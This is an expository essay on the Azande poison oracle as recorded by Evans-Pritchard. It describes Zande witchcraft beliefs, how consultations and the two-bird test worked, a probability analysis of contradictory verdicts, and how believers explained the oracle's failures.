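# The Azande poison oracle and why belief in divination survives its failures

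## The Azande, their oracles and Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork

The Azande are a people of Central Africa who live where South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic meet. ("Azande" is the plural noun, "Zande" the adjective.) In the early twentieth century they took questions about witchcraft, adultery and danger to oracles, procedures whose visible outcome counted as an answer. They most trusted benge, a poisonous red powder made from a forest creeper. An operator gave it to a chicken, and the bird's death or survival settled the question. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande in the late 1920s, and most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from his book, *Witchcraft, oracles and magic among the Azande* (1937).

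### Farmers, princes and conquerors

Around 1900 the Azande farmed, hunted and fished, most of them on thinly wooded savanna. They grew eleusine (a kind of millet), maize, sweet potatoes, cassava, groundnuts and bananas, and considered the termites that swarm every year a delicacy. The tsetse fly, which carries a cattle disease, made herding impossible, but they kept chickens. Eva Gillies, who abridged Evans-Pritchard's book, gives this outline in her introduction, which appeared in Portuguese in Evans-Pritchard (2005), *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*.

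The Azande had no villages. A homestead held a man, his wife or wives and their children, and gardens and strips of bush separated it from the next, where a relative or in-law usually lived. In *Witchcraft*, Evans-Pritchard (1935) writes that Azande liked to live well away from their neighbours partly because they thought witchcraft was less dangerous at a distance. He adds that they would build only on a site for which they had a favourable oracle verdict.

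The Azande also had no single state. Wide belts of empty bush separated their several kingdoms, each ruled by a member of the same clan, the Avongara. Succession followed no fixed rule, and an ambitious son often preferred to set up his own domain rather than serve his father or brother. A king kept the central province and gave the others to his sons, his younger brothers and a few wealthy commoners. Evans-Pritchard usually called all these governors "princes", since their courts worked in much the same way. A prince's deputies dealt with small quarrels. Serious cases, typically witchcraft and adultery, went to the prince, whose own poison oracle gave the verdict.

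Muslim traders and raiders from the north reached the region in the 1850s. European powers followed at the turn of the century and divided it, leaving the Azande under French, Belgian and British rule (Lombard, Braak and Hillary 2024, *Revisiting the Azande*). The best-remembered king in the British part was Gbudwe (also spelled Gbudue), who refused to collaborate and died in 1905. Gillies writes that he died in a clash with British forces, while Lombard and colleagues call the circumstances somewhat disputed. When Evans-Pritchard worked in Gbudwe's former kingdom two decades later, older men still compared every custom with how things had been "when Gbudwe was alive", and remembered that time as a golden age of law. Some of what Evans-Pritchard learned about the old order therefore came from people with a reason to make it sound more orderly than it was.

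### Mangu, ngua and the collapsing granary

The Zande word mangu, which Evans-Pritchard translated as "witchcraft", meant a power in the body, passed from parent to child, by which one person harmed another without any rite or spell. Another word, ngua, covered medicines and magic, good or bad, made from plants and objects.

Mangu was part of everyday life. In his chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, Evans-Pritchard lists a blighted groundnut crop, an empty hunting ground, a sulky wife and a cold reception from a prince among the misfortunes people blamed on it. They usually reacted with annoyance. A man whose hunting failed felt that someone had spoiled it out of spite and that he had done nothing to deserve it. Any commoner might be a witch, but Azande mainly wanted to know whether a particular neighbour was harming them now. Nobody could accuse the Avongara.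 A son could hardly accuse his father either, because he would be declaring that he had inherited the same mangu.

Evans-Pritchard's famous example of a collapsing granary shows most clearly what witchcraft explained for the Azande. A Zande granary was a heavy structure of beams and clay on wooden supports, and people sat under it in the heat of the day to talk, play games or work. Termites ate the supports, so an old granary eventually fell, sometimes injuring people sitting underneath. Every Zande knew about the termites and knew that the people had gone there for the shade. A European would say that the two chains of causes happened to cross, with no further reason. The Azande used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell on these people at that moment. Without witchcraft, they reasoned, either the granary would have stood while the people sat there, or it would have fallen with nobody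 under it.

Azande explained this by comparing it to hunting. When hunters killed an animal, they divided the meat between the man whose spear struck first and the man who plunged in the second spear, and both counted as having killed it. When an elephant killed a man, Azande said that the elephant was the first spear and witchcraft the second. So a belief in mangu did not compete with practical knowledge. Evans-Pritchard tested this by arguing with them. When a boy cut his foot on a tree stump and blamed witchcraft, Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said that he had been watching for stumps, as everyone did, and that most cuts close quickly, while his had festered. Kisanga, a skilled woodcarver, argued in the same way when a bowl split under his tools. He held out the split bowl as evidence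 and said that he knew his wood and his craft, so only a jealous neighbour could be responsible.

No fact about stumps or timber refutes these answers. They explain why the injury happened to this man on this day, and the rival explanation is "chance", which an injured man may well feel is no answer at all. The Azande did not blame witchcraft for everything. They blamed incompetence for a beginner's failures and a broken taboo for some illnesses, and they would not accept witchcraft as an excuse for lying, theft or adultery. Evans-Pritchard heard someone try that excuse only once, after a man had lied to him, and everybody present laughed. He also admitted that no Zande would have set out the doctrine as he did. He pieced it together from dozens of cases and may have made it neater in the process.

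Singling out witchcraft from the other causes was practical because a witch, unlike termites, could be asked to stop. If an oracle named a man as the cause of an illness, he would say that he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blow water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill. The matter usually ended there.

Azande handled deaths differently. They attributed practically every death to witchcraft, and by the 1920s, when British law no longer allowed compensation or an execution, relatives relied on magic (ngua) to kill the unknown witch. When someone in the neighbourhood later died, they asked the oracle whether their magic had killed that person. The dead person's family, meanwhile, blamed witchcraft and made magic in turn. Evans-Pritchard remarked in 1935 that everyone was satisfied and nobody any the worse off. Given enough time and enough neighbours, relatives were very likely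 to find a death that the oracle would attribute to their magic.

Evans-Pritchard distinguished witchcraft from sorcery, his term for harmful magic. A sorcerer can really prepare a medicine and mean it to kill, even if it does nothing, but in his view a witch cannot do what people accuse him of, because no such power exists. On this view, the oracles' chief purpose was to identify who was responsible for acts that nobody had committed.

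### Three oracles, from the dearest to the handiest

Azande trusted the poison oracle more than their other oracles. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a catalogue entry for one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, describes it as the highest authority in Zande matters. It was also more expensive than the others, because a consultation used up chickens and Azande on the Sudanese side had to fetch the poison from the Congo. Its use was reserved for men, in practice mostly married men with households. Women generally had no part in it, although many of the questions were about them.

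The termite oracle, dakpa, came second. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Termite mound in Zandeland* explains that the questioner pushed two sticks part of the way into a termite mound, left them there, and took the answer from which one the termites nibbled. This was free and required only a walk and a night's wait. Anyone could do it, including women, so it served people who lacked poison or the standing to use it. However, one visit could answer very few questions.

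The rubbing-board was the most convenient of the three oracles and the least trusted. It was a small carved wooden table with a fitted lid. Its owner, usually a man past his youth, wetted the surfaces with plant juice and jerked the lid back and forth until it either slid or stuck. He could carry the board with him and put a long list of questions to it in a few minutes. Azande treated its answers as provisional, and on grave matters they took the result to the poison oracle before acting on it. Evans-Pritchard took this ranking from the Azande themselves, and it shows that they considered some oracles more reliable than others and used that distinction in practice.

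The questions covered all areas of life. A man might ask who was making his child ill, whether a house site was safe, or whether he could hunt or travel without coming to harm. After a man died, his kin asked who had caused his death. A husband who suspected adultery could consult the oracle, and an accused man could ask for a test to clear himself. In cases of witchcraft, the questioner supplied the names of people with whom he was already on bad terms, so a verdict against one of them would seldom have surprised him.

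Some of these questions had outcomes that anyone could check. If the verdict was that a hunt would be safe and a buffalo gored the hunter, the failure was plain. But if the verdict was that a certain neighbour's witchcraft was causing a fever, no later event could directly disprove it. The patient might recover or die, and neither outcome would show whose mangu had caused the fever, if anyone's.

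The answers could not have contained this knowledge, even if witches existed, because none of the three oracles had any connection with them. Whether a chicken survives depends on the strength of the powder, the amount it swallows and the bird's constitution. Termites prefer one piece of wood to another for reasons unrelated to the question. The rubbing-board is slightly different, since a man moved the lid with his own hand, and its answers may have reflected what he already suspected.

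### Twenty months in the field, and a book in two sizes

Evans-Pritchard read history at Oxford, then studied anthropology at the London School of Economics under C. G. Seligman and Bronislaw Malinowski. He reached the Azande in late 1926 through Seligman's contacts in the government of the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan, which Britain and Egypt formally ruled together. He spent twenty months there over several trips. He finished his fieldwork there in 1930, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Edward Evan Evans-Pritchard (1902-1973)*. The colonial government invited him and paid most of the costs, as he acknowledged on the first page of the book, which he dedicated to the local district commissioner, Major Larken.

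By then that government had changed the society he had come to study. To control sleeping sickness, it had moved people out of their scattered homesteads into settlements along the new roads, where he did much of his work. Government courts took no account of oracle verdicts, but people still consulted the poison oracle in their private affairs, and he could watch them do it. He had to rely largely on what older men told him about the princes' courts at their height. These two kinds of evidence deserve different weight, though the book describes both in the present tense.

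Near the end of his life, Evans-Pritchard described his methods in *Some Reminiscences and Reflections on Fieldwork* (1973). He learned Zande and used no interpreter. He never took notes in public, but wrote them from memory when he got home. Most of his information came from two servants, two paid informants and the people who drifted in and out of his house with them. For a while he also had a clerk, the only young man he found who could write Zande, whom a mission had dismissed for marrying a divorced woman. Women, apart from elderly matrons, were too shy to say much. The Avongara were charming hosts but changed the subject whenever he asked about their customs. The book therefore relies mainly on the accounts of commoner men who were willing to work for a European, and who he thought might be looking for a way out of their family obligations. He saw little use in questionnaires or statistics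 among people who could not read and would not have answered, so the book contains many cases but no real measure of how often the oracle went wrong.

Evans-Pritchard took up the study of witchcraft because the Azande talked about it every day, not because he had planned to. He had brought with him a problem from the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, who had argued that "primitive" peoples had a mentality of their own. Evans-Pritchard came to reject this view. He described the Azande as intelligent, practical and sometimes sceptical people who still relied on the poison oracle.

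Evans-Pritchard also relied on the oracle, up to a point, because nobody would willingly hunt or travel with him unless he could produce a verdict that all would be well. He later wrote of Zande ideas about witchcraft that "in a kind of way I believed them", although he had rejected them at home and did so again afterwards. This is one man's recollection after more than forty years, but it suggests that an oracle can keep its authority partly because even someone who thinks witches are impossible may need companions who will travel only if the poisoned chickens give a favourable verdict.

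The 1937 book ran to 558 pages, with a foreword by Seligman, and cost more than most students could afford. Most people who know the work today have read Gillies's 1976 abridgement, which is 265 pages long including her introduction. The anthropologist T. O. Beidelman, a former student of Evans-Pritchard's, called the editing "execrable". The abridgement omits much of the detail, the long passages in which Azande speak for themselves, the dedication to Larken and the statement about funding. Lombard and colleagues think these cuts have affected the book's reputation, since later critics have accused Evans-Pritchard of ignoring the colonial setting and making Zande life look too orderly.

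The oracle's answers carried no information about witches. The Azande kept trusting it even though they could see that some answers contradicted others or turned out wrong.

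## Field observation: how a question was put to the poison

Evans-Pritchard watched men consult the poison oracle over many months, sometimes with his own supply of benge and sometimes with theirs. When he did not understand a step, he could ask any adult to explain it. He knew mainly from hearsay how men gathered the poison. He once travelled to the Belgian Congo to see it gathered, but had to return home because of malaria and dysentery.

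### The place, the people and the taboos

Preparations began the night before, when a householder sent a young son to take some chickens off their perches and put them in a basket. If the boy waited until morning, the birds could escape into the gardens, and the chase would reveal the man's plans to the women, the neighbours and perhaps a witch. Azande kept chickens mainly for the oracle. Few men owned more than a dozen grown birds and some owned none, so they saved the hens for breeding and used young males when they could tell the sex. Older men advised against using full-grown birds because they said these died before the poison had heard the whole case.

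The men usually met between eight and nine in the morning, when the dew had dried but the sun was not yet strong. They chose a spot at the edge of the gardens or in the bush, hidden by tall grass. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum's notes on a 1927 photograph, the distance from the houses kept the matter secret and protected the poison from pollution and witchcraft.

The owner supplied the poison, the operator prepared it and gave it to the chickens, and the questioner sat a few metres away and spoke to the poison. The questioner was nearly always the owner or a friend who had brought his own chickens and questions. The operator was usually a boy between 12 and 16.

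Both the operator and the questioner had to observe certain taboos beforehand. They had to abstain from sex for five or six days, and from elephant meat, fish and two slimy vegetables for three or four. They could not smoke hashish either. Men disagreed about the exact number of days, but they agreed that someone who had broken a taboo could ruin the poison by touching it or even coming near it. Owners therefore liked to use an operator who was in mourning, since mourners already kept the same taboos. A man who had slept with a woman would decline the job by saying that he had eaten mboyo, one of the two vegetables, and everyone understood. A man who did not want the job could give the same excuse. The others generally had to take a man's word about what he had done that week.

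### Dosing the bird and speaking to the poison

The operator went ahead of the others with a gourd of water. He trampled down the grass, dug a small hole and lined it with a broad leaf to serve as a basin. He made a cup and a filter from other leaves and a little brush from grass. He stripped fibre from nearby branches to tie the legs of any birds that survived. He waited to wet the powder until everyone had arrived. The men then discussed in low voices whose bird should go first and how to word the question.

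When the operator added water, the powder fizzed. He worked it into a paste with his fingertips, took a chicken, folded its wings over its legs and pinned it between his toes. Evans-Pritchard photographed the next step, and the Pitt Rivers Museum gives his caption: "The operator is twirling a brush in the poison with his right hand." The operator wrapped the wet brush in the leaf filter, held the beak open and squeezed the liquid down the bird's throat. Then he jerked its head up and down to make it swallow.

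The questioner then began to speak to the poison inside the bird. After about two minutes the operator usually gave a second dose. According to Evans-Pritchard, a small chicken got two doses and a larger one three, and nobody gave more than four. If the usual number had no visible effect, the operator might add another. The questioner kept talking, stopping only to give instructions, such as to shake the bird with the foot. After the last dose the operator picked up the bird by the legs and jerked it back and forth while the questioner pleaded more urgently. The operator then put the bird on the ground.

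The speech followed a pattern but had no fixed wording. The questioner alternated between telling the poison to kill the bird if something was true and telling it to spare the bird if it was false. He pointed at the man who wanted to know and gave the man's name, home and father's name. He began his account well before the events in question and argued through the facts as he would in a prince's court, so a single question could take five or ten minutes. He sat cross-legged and tapped the ground with a stick. If he wanted the poison to consider sorcery and ignore witchcraft, he pulled up some grass to stand for the witchcraft, showed it to the poison and threw it behind him. He rarely spoke plainly. In an adultery case, for instance, he might say that the man's navel had joined the woman's. If he forgot a relevant point, someone interrupted and he added it.

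The others behaved as if a superior were present. They tucked in their bark-cloth, laid their spears flat and avoided all talk unrelated to the consultation.

The men generally knew the result after the bird had spent about two minutes in the operator's hand. A dying chicken went into spasms, opened and closed its wings and vomited. Evans-Pritchard's caption to a photograph in the Pitt Rivers Museum describes one as "at its last gasp". Some birds walked away scratching at the ground, and others seemed well until the operator put them down, then collapsed. The operator often dragged a dead bird in a half circle around the poison to show the poison the body. Someone cut off a wing as evidence. The survivors went home, and nobody used the same bird twice in one day.

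### The second test

For a serious question, the men repeated the test on a second chicken with the meaning of death and survival reversed, and the verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other survived. Suppose they asked whether a man had committed adultery and told the poison to kill the first bird if he had. If it died, they told the poison to spare the second bird if that answer was true. If the first bird survived, the second had to die to confirm the answer.

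| First bird | Second bird | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Survives | Valid: guilty |
| Survives | Dies | Valid: innocent |
| Dies | Dies | Contradiction, no verdict |
| Survives | Survives | Contradiction, no verdict |

A test on a single bird always produces an answer, since the bird must either live or die. The second test gave the Azande a regular chance to see the oracle's results contradict each other, and they insisted on it for any dispute between two people, above all in legal cases.

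In other cases they often postponed the second test or skipped it. A man could start paying bridewealth to his future father-in-law after one favourable test and leave the other for months, although the woman would not come to live with him permanently until both were complete. Evans-Pritchard noticed that men liked to get a good answer first and put off the test that might contradict it as long as they could. An earlier answer from the termites or the rubbing-board could also replace one test. On minor matters the men were often satisfied if the poison had killed at least one bird and spared at least one during the session. If four birds survived and the fifth died, they could accept all five answers, even when the questions were unrelated.

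### Two consultations, bird by bird

Evans-Pritchard printed two consultations in full so that readers could see how many birds died and in what order. Many of the questions concerned members of his own household and their relatives.

Evans-Pritchard considered one of the two consultations entirely successful. In it, three men took turns asking about three problems, using eight birds. Mekana went first. An earlier consultation had shown that his wife was in danger, and he asked whether the harm came from his own homestead or her grandfather's. The bird was to die if the harm came from the grandfather's homestead, and it died after one dose. Evans-Pritchard thought the question was oddly worded because it left out every other household. Next, Kisanga asked whether the rubbing-board had been right that a man called Sueyo had made him ill by magic. The bird survived two doses, so the poison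 oracle had contradicted the rubbing-board. The third man, whom Evans-Pritchard calls X, asked whether someone named Basa had caused his mother's illness. That bird also survived two doses, which meant no.

In Mekana's second test, the bird was to die if the harm came from his own homestead. It survived, which gave him a valid verdict against the grandfather's household. He later asked his father-in-law to have the women there blow water as a sign of goodwill, but did not dare accuse any one of them. X asked about the women in the household of another man, Y. The bird died, which meant they were to blame. Kisanga asked whether the sorcerer lived on their own side of the new government settlement, and his bird survived, which meant no. Mekana asked if he had anything more to fear, and again the bird survived. Finally, X asked whether Y himself had encouraged the women, and the bird died. X's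 accusation against Y rested on this single test, though he could repeat the question another day.

The other consultation went badly. The men first asked whether a man should keep the mourning taboos until magic had avenged the death of a certain Magadi. The bird died, meaning yes. They then asked whether keeping the taboos would kill the man, and the second bird also died. These answers conflicted, because the man had to stay alive to complete the vengeance. A third bird survived, meaning that a man with a deep ulcer could safely stay in the settlement. The men then asked where Bamina should live. Two birds died, meaning he would die in both his new homestead and his old one. Another survived, meaning he would be safe in a settlement called Ndoruma's. The next bird had to die to confirm this, but it survived too. Finally, the men asked whether either of two named men was threatening Bamina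 by witchcraft or magic. The last bird died, meaning yes, but this did not show which of the two it was, and the poison then ran out.

The counts below come from adding up Evans-Pritchard's records. They treat the two questions about mourning as a pair of tests, as he did.

| Consultation | Birds | Died | Survived | Pairs of tests | Valid | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mekana, Kisanga and X | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
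| Magadi and Bamina | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the sixteen birds died. This agrees with Evans-Pritchard's general remark that birds recovered about as often as they died, but the sample is very small and he chose both examples himself.

### What was in the powder, and how Azande tried it out

In Mekana's consultation, the three birds that died had each swallowed one dose, while the five that survived had each swallowed two. The operator probably gave a second dose only when the first had shown little effect, so the hardier birds got more poison.

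Evans-Pritchard took some of the powder to England, where Professor R. Robinson analysed it. Robinson had too little to identify the active substance, but he could tell that it was an alkaloid (one of a large class of plant compounds, many of them poisonous). It resembled strychnine in many of its reactions and was probably a mixture of at least two alkaloids. The Pitt Rivers Museum describes benge as a strychnine-type poison from the root of a creeper.

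Strychnine blocks receptors in the spinal cord for glycine, which normally restrains the nerves driving the muscles. In people this causes stiffness and spasms, and *Strychnine poisoning due to traditional Chinese medicine* notes that even trivial stimuli can set them off. If benge acted on chickens in the same way, the jerking may have helped bring on the convulsions. That would fit Evans-Pritchard's observation that most birds showed serious effects only after the operator had lifted and jerked them. This remains a guess, because the evidence comes from human patients and a related poison.

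It is harder to say why one chicken died and another lived. The operator squeezed out each dose by hand, and the birds ranged from small chicks to half-grown cocks. The paste also varied, because men used the same powder up to four times and sometimes mixed fresh powder with old. Any of these differences could determine whether a bird died if the usual dose was close to lethal. Evans-Pritchard wrote that observation alone could not explain the deaths and that finding any regularity in them would require laboratory experiments. His records give the number of doses but not the weight of the birds or the amount of poison each one swallowed.

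The Azande knew that powders differed in strength, and they tested each new batch before trusting it. They wanted it to kill some birds and spare others. If it killed one after another, they suspected that the gatherers had taken the wrong variety of creeper, and they wrapped up the powder and left it for a few months to "cool". If four medium-sized chickens in a row were unharmed, they stopped the test and later threw the powder away. They could also question the powder about itself, telling it to kill the bird if it was good poison and spare the bird if it was useless.

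In another trial, held at full moon, a man would point out two spears to the poison and tell it to kill the chicken if he was going to climb into the sky that day and pierce the moon with them. If the chicken died, the Azande judged the powder spoiled. Unlike the other trials, this one checked the oracle against an answer everybody already knew. But it used only one bird, so a powder that killed half of all chickens would pass half the time. When a packet failed, the Azande blamed that packet and went on trusting the oracle.

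### Could the operator decide the result?

Evans-Pritchard gave eight reasons for thinking that the operator did not cheat, though people in England who heard about the procedure often assumed he did. The audience sat close by, had a stake in the answer and directed much of what the operator did. Operators seemed to know no better than anyone else what would happen, and Evans-Pritchard saw birds die when the operator needed them to live, and the reverse. Most adult men knew how to do the job, so they would have been hard to fool. A man who wanted to know which witch was harming his family had no reason to rig the answer, since he would then appease the wrong person and stay in danger. An operator who could control the birds would hardly have let two tests of the same question contradict each other almost half the time.

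The contradictions are the best of these arguments because they concern results, while most of the others concern motives. A weaker argument is that the Azande did not know benge was a natural poison and so could not imagine tampering with the dose. Evans-Pritchard often heard men say during a consultation that the paste was too weak or that a bird had had enough. They clearly knew that the dose mattered, even if they thought it helped the oracle to answer. The men were watching the bird while they decided whether to give it more or shake it harder. Their hopes could have influenced those decisions without anyone meaning to cheat, and Evans-Pritchard's records are too brief to rule this out.

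### How often two birds would agree by chance

If the birds' fate had nothing to do with the question, we can calculate how often the two tests should agree. (This arithmetic is not Evans-Pritchard's.) Let p be the chance that any one bird dies, and suppose that one bird's result does not affect the other's. The chance that the first dies and the second survives is p(1−p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. So the probability of a valid verdict is 2p(1−p).

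| Chance that a bird dies | Valid "yes" | Valid "no" | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 68% |

The formula is equivalent to ½ − 2(p − ½)². The subtracted term is never negative, so valid verdicts can never make up more than half of the total, and they reach half only when a bird is as likely to die as to live. Evans-Pritchard's "practically half" is therefore about what we would expect from powder that killed half the birds and carried no information. In the two printed consultations, two of the three pairs were contradictory, but this shows very little, because with even odds two or more contradictions in three pairs would occur half the time.

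Valid verdicts also split evenly between yes and no, however strong the powder is. A gambler can get a fair result from a bent coin in the same way, by tossing it twice, ignoring matching pairs and using the first toss of any other pair. Leeson (2014), in *Oracles*, compares benge to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. The comparison suits the double test particularly well, because repeating the question removed any bias towards death or survival.

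These results depend on the two birds being independent and equally likely to die, which was not always true. Two birds given the same unusually strong powder would both tend to die. If half of all packets killed 80% of birds and the other half killed 20%, half the birds would die overall, but two tests from the same packet would give a valid verdict only 32% of the time. The Azande reduced this problem by testing powders first and throwing out extreme batches, so they tended to keep the powders that killed closest to half the birds. A powder that killed one bird in ten would spare four in a row 66% of the time, so they would usually throw it away in the bush. A powder that killed half would spare four in a row only 6% of the time.

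Evans-Pritchard noticed that operators sometimes gave fewer doses in the second test to save poison, which could have had the opposite effect. Suppose this lowered the chance of death from 60% for the first bird to 40% for the second. Then 36% of pairs would give a death followed by a survival, and 16% a survival followed by a death. The share of pairs giving a valid verdict would rise slightly above half, and more than two thirds of those verdicts would go to whichever answer the men had linked to the first bird's death. When that answer was "guilty", giving fewer doses in the second test would have worked against the accused.

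The rate of contradiction shows that the oracle was not accurate, but not that it was worthless. If each test had been right 90% of the time, the two tests would have agreed in 82% of cases, and Evans-Pritchard would surely have noticed. If each had been right 60% of the time, they would have agreed in only 52%, which no observer could tell from half without counting hundreds of pairs. The better reason for thinking the oracle worthless is that nothing connected the poison with witches or adulterers.

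The Azande saw far fewer failures when they accepted single tests. On minor matters, it was often enough that at least one bird died and at least one survived. With powder that killed half the birds, five birds would meet that standard about 94% of the time, while five unrelated questions would all pass a proper double test about 3% of the time.

Evans-Pritchard kept benge for his household, let neighbours bring their chickens to it and followed its decisions. He wrote that he found this as satisfactory a way of running his home and affairs as any other he knew. He did not say that the answers were right. Much of their value to him was probably that his companions would not travel without a favourable verdict. Many household decisions, such as whether to set out this week or next, also turn out well enough either way, so tossing a coin would have worked about as well if his neighbours had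 believed in it.

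## Field observation: how wrong answers were explained

When tests on two birds gave contradictory answers, the men looked for whatever had spoiled the result instead of concluding that the poison could not reveal the truth. Evans-Pritchard called their explanations "secondary elaborations" of belief, because they accounted for a failure with ideas from the same system of belief and so preserved it. A man who blamed a witch for a bad verdict rejected that verdict but reaffirmed that witches exist and that the poison answers correctly when they don't interfere. Evans-Pritchard wrote that Azande expected contradictions and even took them as proof of the oracle's accuracy, since they believed only some outside power could make it err.

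### Eight explanations for a bad answer

Evans-Pritchard lists eight causes that Azande gave for the oracle's failures: the wrong variety of creeper, a broken taboo, witchcraft, the anger of those who owned the forest where the creeper grew, the age of the poison, angry ghosts, sorcery and repeated use. Their choice depended largely on how the birds had behaved.

Azande called the proper creeper nawada and the wrong one andegi, and they blamed andegi only when new powder killed every bird. If a packet that had already worked well began killing every bird, they usually blamed witchcraft.

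When the powder killed nothing, Azande generally blamed a broken taboo. In the 1920s, Azande in the Sudan often bought their powder from Azande in the Congo, and any of the middlemen might have touched it after having sex or eating fish. Azande believed that one such touch ruined the powder permanently. The buyer could not find out how these men had behaved, so he could neither confirm the explanation nor rule it out.

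Azande usually blamed witchcraft for contradictory answers. If both birds died, or both lived after the powder had killed another bird that day, they concluded that the powder was evidently strong enough and that something must have interfered with that one question. They reasoned that a witch would block only the question that concerned him, so they could ignore the contradiction and put other questions to the same powder. They usually stopped only after several errors in a row. Sometimes they asked the powder whether witchcraft was troubling it. They might also say that the operator was in a bad condition, meaning that the witchcraft around him had passed to the poison.

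Azande used the other explanations less often or disagreed about them. A man might say the owners of the forest were angry, but his listeners seldom believed him, because he was plainly trying to avoid blame for bringing home bad powder. Some said ghosts could corrupt the poison if the gatherer forgot to give his father a share. Some said powder weakened with age, but many denied this and blamed a broken taboo or witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard includes sorcery in the list but says little about how it spoiled the poison. When powder failed after several uses, Azande called it exhausted and suggested no mystical cause. They were probably right, since each wetting would have washed out some of the active substance.

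Experienced men could also interpret how a bird reacted to the poison. A long series of spasms probably meant that a witch was trying to influence the verdict. If a bird seemed to be dying and suddenly recovered, they took it as a sign that something bad threatened the operator. Azande also thought the poison might see more than the men had asked about. If a man asked whether he would fall ill this month when he was going to fall ill the next, the poison would try to tell him through one chicken that he would be well this month and ill the next. A man called Mbira boasted that he had once argued so forcefully with an apparently dead bird that it revived.

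### One contradiction from start to finish

Evans-Pritchard discusses failed predictions mostly in general terms. His fullest record of a failure covers two contradictions in the consultation about Magadi and Bamina, where he wrote down both what the men said and what the birds did.

When the tests on the first two birds gave conflicting answers about the mourning taboos for Magadi, one of those present suggested that the question was wrong, because Magadi had died of leprosy and nobody should avenge such a death. The others rejected this. Evans-Pritchard records no other explanation for the contradiction. The men went on to their next question with the same powder.

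After the warnings about both of Bamina's homesteads, the two tests on Ndoruma's settlement contradicted each other. One man said the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another said the oracle had seen a serious misfortune short of death and had chosen this way to warn Bamina. The group took all the answers as a bad omen and began to discuss who was threatening Bamina. Mbira thought it must be a sorcerer, because a witch leaves a man alone once he moves house, and this danger seemed to follow Bamina from place to place.

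So they asked the same powder about two men by name. The contradiction had given no verdict, but one bird later it had led to two suspects. Evans-Pritchard does not record anyone suggesting that they fetch fresh powder before asking such a serious question.

The list of eight causes includes none of the three explanations the men offered (the leprosy, the tiredness and the warning). The group rejected the leprosy explanation, although it would have resolved the contradiction. Azande did not accept every excuse, just as they did not accept witchcraft as an excuse for lying or adultery.

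### Answers that events could not contradict

The men seldom needed to explain away a failed prediction, because they mostly asked questions whose answers later events could not contradict. Evans-Pritchard gives the example of a man who asks whether he will die if he builds his house in a certain place. If the answer is yes, he builds somewhere else and never learns what would have happened. Similarly, a father who is told that his son will die if a certain man sponsors him at his circumcision will choose another sponsor, so that prediction is never tested either.

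A man could check a favourable answer, but it was likely to come true anyway. He might learn that a bride would not die in the next few years, or that his eleusine would do well on a certain plot. Most young women would have lived that long, and eleusine is a hardy crop.

Together these two effects could make a worthless oracle look very accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that one house site in fifty would prove fatal and that a hundred men each toss a coin to decide whether to build on their chosen site. About fifty men get a warning and build elsewhere. The other fifty build, and about forty-nine of them come to no harm. Anyone who counted only the verdicts that people could check would find the coin right about 98% of the time and would never discover a false warning.

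Custom also kept the questions vague about time. Azande asked the poison oracle about the usual subjects, such as sickness, death, long journeys, moving house and vengeance, and these rarely produced a prediction that could fail by the following evening. They did not ask whether they would kill an antelope the next day, though Evans-Pritchard did not think they avoided such questions deliberately.

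Some verdicts failed, as when a man received a favourable answer and then came to harm on a hunt. Azande could say that this particular poison had been bad, or that the verdict had been correct when given and a witch had intervened afterwards. The second explanation was always available because Azande thought a verdict revealed the present state of the mystical forces around a person, which could change. Evans-Pritchard often saw people respond to a warning of illness by waiting a few days and asking again about the coming month. The warning counted as right even if no illness came, because the threat was taken to have passed.

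### Twenty-two reasons why magic seemed to work

Elsewhere in the book, Evans-Pritchard gives twenty-two numbered reasons why Azande did not see that their magic was futile. He is writing there about magic (ngua), mainly medicines and their rites. He says that some of the reasons apply only to important medicines and others to mystical beliefs in general, so not all of them explain trust in the poison oracle. He did not group or rank them, so the grouping below is only one way to arrange them.

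| Type | Evans-Pritchard's reasons, in brief | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Excuses and mutual support | Witchcraft, oracles and magic prove one another; other mystical ideas explain any failure in advance; doubt about some medicines and magicians supports the rest | 3 |
| Claims that are hard to contradict | Magic mostly works against unseen powers; people identify its victim only after a death; the beliefs are vague | 3 |
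| Results likely to come anyway | The desired event does follow the rite; people ask for likely events; they claim only that magic improves the result; they combine it with practical work | 4 |
| Failures that nobody compares | People do not generalise from failures; conflicting beliefs come up on different occasions; families do not pool their experience; people do not know the real causes; they do not test their medicines | 5 |
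| Authority and other people's word | People inherit the beliefs; accepted opinion outweighs one person's experience; kin must perform certain rites; people credit success to magic; rulers support vengeance magic; stories tell of its achievements; foreigners vouch for their own medicines | 7 |

None of the twenty-two reasons covers advice that cannot be tested once someone follows it, because medicines do not give advice. The closest case is a man who uses a medicine every year to improve his termite catch, so he never sees what he would catch without it. Rain magic was more likely to seem to work, because people used it to bring rain in the rainy season and to hold rain back in the dry season.

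Suppose a man falls sick after drinking beer at a neighbour's house. He believes that his host used sorcery against him. The host believes that the guest had bewitched the eleusine used to brew the beer, and that this made the guest ill. Each has an explanation that suits him, and normally neither has any reason to compare it with the other's.

Azande also knew things about benge that they seldom connected. They knew that a dog might die if it ate a chicken killed by the oracle. Some old men ate these chickens themselves, after removing the stomach and neck and trying to clean out the poison. When Evans-Pritchard objected, they asked what harm the poison could do if nobody was putting a question to it. Mekana joked that it would be fun to address the poison in an old man's belly and tell it to kill him if he had slept with his wife the night before.

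On another occasion Evans-Pritchard asked a man what would happen if an operator kept dosing a bird that ought to live. The man supposed that it would burst sooner or later. He would not agree that the extra poison would kill it, unless the questioner suddenly reversed the question so that the right answer required a death. Evans-Pritchard concluded that the conflict between what Azande saw and what they believed became obvious only when someone wrote the two down side by side. He may be right, but the men who cleaned the chickens before eating them evidently had some idea that the powder was dangerous even when nobody was consulting the oracle.

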